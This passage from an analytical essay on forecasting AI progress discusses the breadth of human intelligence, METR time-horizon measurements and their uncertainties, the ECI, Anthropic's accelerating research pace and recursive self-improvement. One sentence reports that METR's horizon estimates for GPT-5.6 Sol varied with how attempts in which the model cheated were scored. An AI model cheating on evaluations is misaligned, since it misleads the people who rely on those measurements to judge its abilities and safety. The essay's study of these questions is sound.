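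His second idea is that brains did not evolve for chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful computer so that it runs only Minecraft. To do her sums, she has to build a slow calculator out of the game's blocks. A bad chess player might similarly be using a tiny part of a very capable brain. But Alexander notes that driving uses abilities that brains did evolve for, and self-driving cars had also spent years being better than the worst human drivers and worse than the best.

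He also considers the possibility that a machine may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls within the human range. He finds it odd that this should happen so often. The bias in the sample explains much of this, because people stop making the comparison when the machine's average is far from theirs.

Alexander thinks the best explanation is that humans really are far beyond other animals, which leaves room for large differences among people. On an imaginary "Zoological IQ" scale, a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Suppose an AI takes five years to go from 10 to 20. If it keeps gaining the same number of points every year, it needs 75 years to get from the village idiot to Einstein. If it doubles its score every five years, it needs ten. So even if people agreed on the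 scores, they couldn't predict when AI would reach Einstein's level without knowing how progress works. He also finds this explanation worrying, because if evolution raised intelligence so far so quickly, it may be easy to raise it further.

Practice is a simpler explanation for the games. One participant in *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that training mostly determines how well a typical person does, and notes that a thousand years ago most people could not write or do arithmetic. A chess beginner and a champion differ by many years of study as well as talent. The 49 years in chess are therefore weak evidence about the distance between two equally trained brains, which Yudkowsky's drawing shows, and better evidence about when a machine can replace a trained professional.

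### The fast crossings of 2025 and 2026

Recent progress looks more like Yudkowsky's forecast. In July 2025, Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 per cent of a corrected version with 43 problems instead of 50.

The change in percentage exaggerates how sudden the improvement was, because on an S-shaped curve like the ECI's, even a steadily improving model passes quickly through the middle scores. A model that solves one research problem in twenty already does better than nearly every human, so those 14 months cover only the far end of the human range.

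On the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 fell well short of an educated adult in mathematics in 2023. Three and a half years later, a model could solve nearly all of Tier 4. Models had gone from below the level of an educated adult to the level of research problems in about a fourteenth of the time the same crossing took in chess. Within six months, models went from failing almost completely at ARC-AGI-3's games to needing fewer moves than the median person.

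Computing helps to explain the difference. Another of Alexander's readers points out that early chess programs searched every line of play, so even exponentially faster computers let them look only a little further ahead. Today's developers use far more money and data to improve one general system, which gets better at many tasks at once. The old crossing times are therefore a poor guide to the next ones. But neither history gives a single speed for crossing the human range, because it has varied with the task, the method and the effort.

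### Forecasting with the time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, publishes the single number that forecasters now use most, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* calls it perhaps only a slight exaggeration to say that METR's chart is holding up the global stock market.

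METR records how long people take to complete each task, then fits an S-shaped curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The 50 per cent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the appeal. No benchmark is both easy enough for a model from 2019 and hard enough for a recent one, but human working time puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of eight hours on the same scale. Working time also has a true zero, which the ECI lacks.

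A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50 per cent success and 27 minutes for 80 per cent. METR has not measured horizons for higher success rates, but extending the same curve gives rough figures.

| Required success rate | Claude Opus 4.5's horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
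| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 99% | about 7 seconds |

The last figure is a rough extrapolation, since it lies far from the tasks that determine the curve. But an employer who cannot easily check a model's work needs a success rate closer to 99 per cent than to 50.

As models improve, the estimates also become less certain, because few tasks are too hard for them. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest of these is 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

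Equal ratios of human time may also not be equal steps in difficulty for a machine. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

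This correction probably makes recent progress look more impressive. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, mostly in the range where doublings are easier. It then rose 18-fold in the next 14 months, even though each doubling was harder.

The time people take to do a task is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises the care METR took over its problems but calls the premise that human time measures difficulty flawed. One problem, writing code to match payments across currencies and time zones, took experts an average of 23 hours 37 minutes. A person might need just as long to copy out a telephone directory, which a computer does in a moment. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and that its tasks involve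 no other agents, few scarce resources and little punishment for mistakes.

### Extrapolating from horizons and from the ECI

The date when a trend reaches a milestone depends heavily on these choices. The table shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, a working month, if it starts from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and doubles every four months.

| Starting horizon | One-month horizon |
|---|---|
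| 66 hours (top of METR's interval) | July 2026 |
| 12 hours (central estimate) | May 2027 |
| 5 hours (bottom of METR's interval) | October 2027 |
| About 1.1 hours (80% success, if the gap is the same as for Opus 4.5) | July 2028 |

Because growth is exponential, a tenfold disagreement about today's models changes the forecast date by little more than a year. Such forecasts are therefore fairly robust to errors in the starting point, but much less so to errors in the growth rate. If the horizon doubled every eight months instead of every four, the central date would be August 2028.

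The ECI gives a similar forecast. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. The index rose 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, which implies four doublings in 14 months, or one every three and a half months. The agreement between the two measures is weak confirmation because both consist mostly of well-defined tasks with checkable answers. If progress on such tasks is a poor guide to progress on other work, both forecasts will be wrong.

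Naam compares the horizons estimated from the ECI with records of real work inside AI companies. He estimates from those records that models complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80 per cent success, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear requests and faulty tools. The horizons estimated from the ECI are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and somebody who knows the particular field might finish up to ten times faster. A tenfold adjustment would leave the ECI estimates about three or four times as long.

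A fixed 33-fold gap would delay the forecast by only about 20 months, because it equals about five doublings. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real tasks lengthened far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicted. A few months of data from one company cannot establish a rate, but evidence of this kind would show whether the index still tracks useful work.

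METR's updated assessment from November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A single time horizon for all these tasks would depend on how many of each kind METR chose to include.

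### Two years of progress in one

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

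The phrase "two years of progress in one" treats a point gained in 2026 as equal to one gained in 2024, but whether they are equal depends on the curve assumed in the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR itself raised: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter writer Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump and no lasting change of pace. The case for acceleration is much stronger when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, but outsiders cannot test them.

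METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made research roughly 1.7 times as fast. Naam notes a competing analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the change.

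### What different forecasts require

Many forecasts about AI do not need one scale for all minds, though people often discuss them as if they did.

| Forecast | What it requires |
|---|---|
| AI will pass Einstein soon after it passes the village idiot | A full ordering with meaningful distances |
| AI will match top experts at virtually all mental tasks | Dominance over a stated group on a stated list of tasks |
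| Models will finish month-long programming tasks in 2027 | A trend on one kind of task |
| AI will greatly accelerate AI research | One decisive ability |

The forecast about Einstein is the most fragile, because it fails if the order or the distances on the scale have no clear meaning. A forecast of dominance needs only a fixed list of tasks, but it tends to give later dates, since it can't come true until models surpass people at the last ability. After passing everyone in mathematics, models could take years longer to do so at planning a long project or judging a research idea.

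The last forecast could come true while AI remained worse than people at many things. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is one example. A system could do AI research without being able to decorate a bathroom or pilot a drone, and it could then work on its own weaknesses. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains the concern about recursive self-improvement (RSI), which is that each model helps to build the next one sooner, leaving less time to check that it is safe.

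*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares this process to a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron releases k further neutrons on average. Suppose an improvement worth one unit enables further improvements worth k units, and these enable k² more. If k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k), which is 2 units when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something lowers k. The speed of growth also depends on how long each cycle takes. In the first reactor, k was 1.0006 and the neutrons doubled every two minutes, because some appeared only after a delay. With the same k and no delay, they would have doubled every tenth of a second.

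For AI, a cycle includes training runs and experiments, which take time. The size of k also depends on the units used to measure improvement, so general intelligence is a bad choice. Research speed is a better one because it has a true zero, so it makes sense to ask whether a model that makes research twice as fast leads to a successor that makes it four times as fast. A single reading of 1.7 doesn't answer this. Answering it would take readings from successive models and evidence about what slows research down. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion, and Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version of the report.
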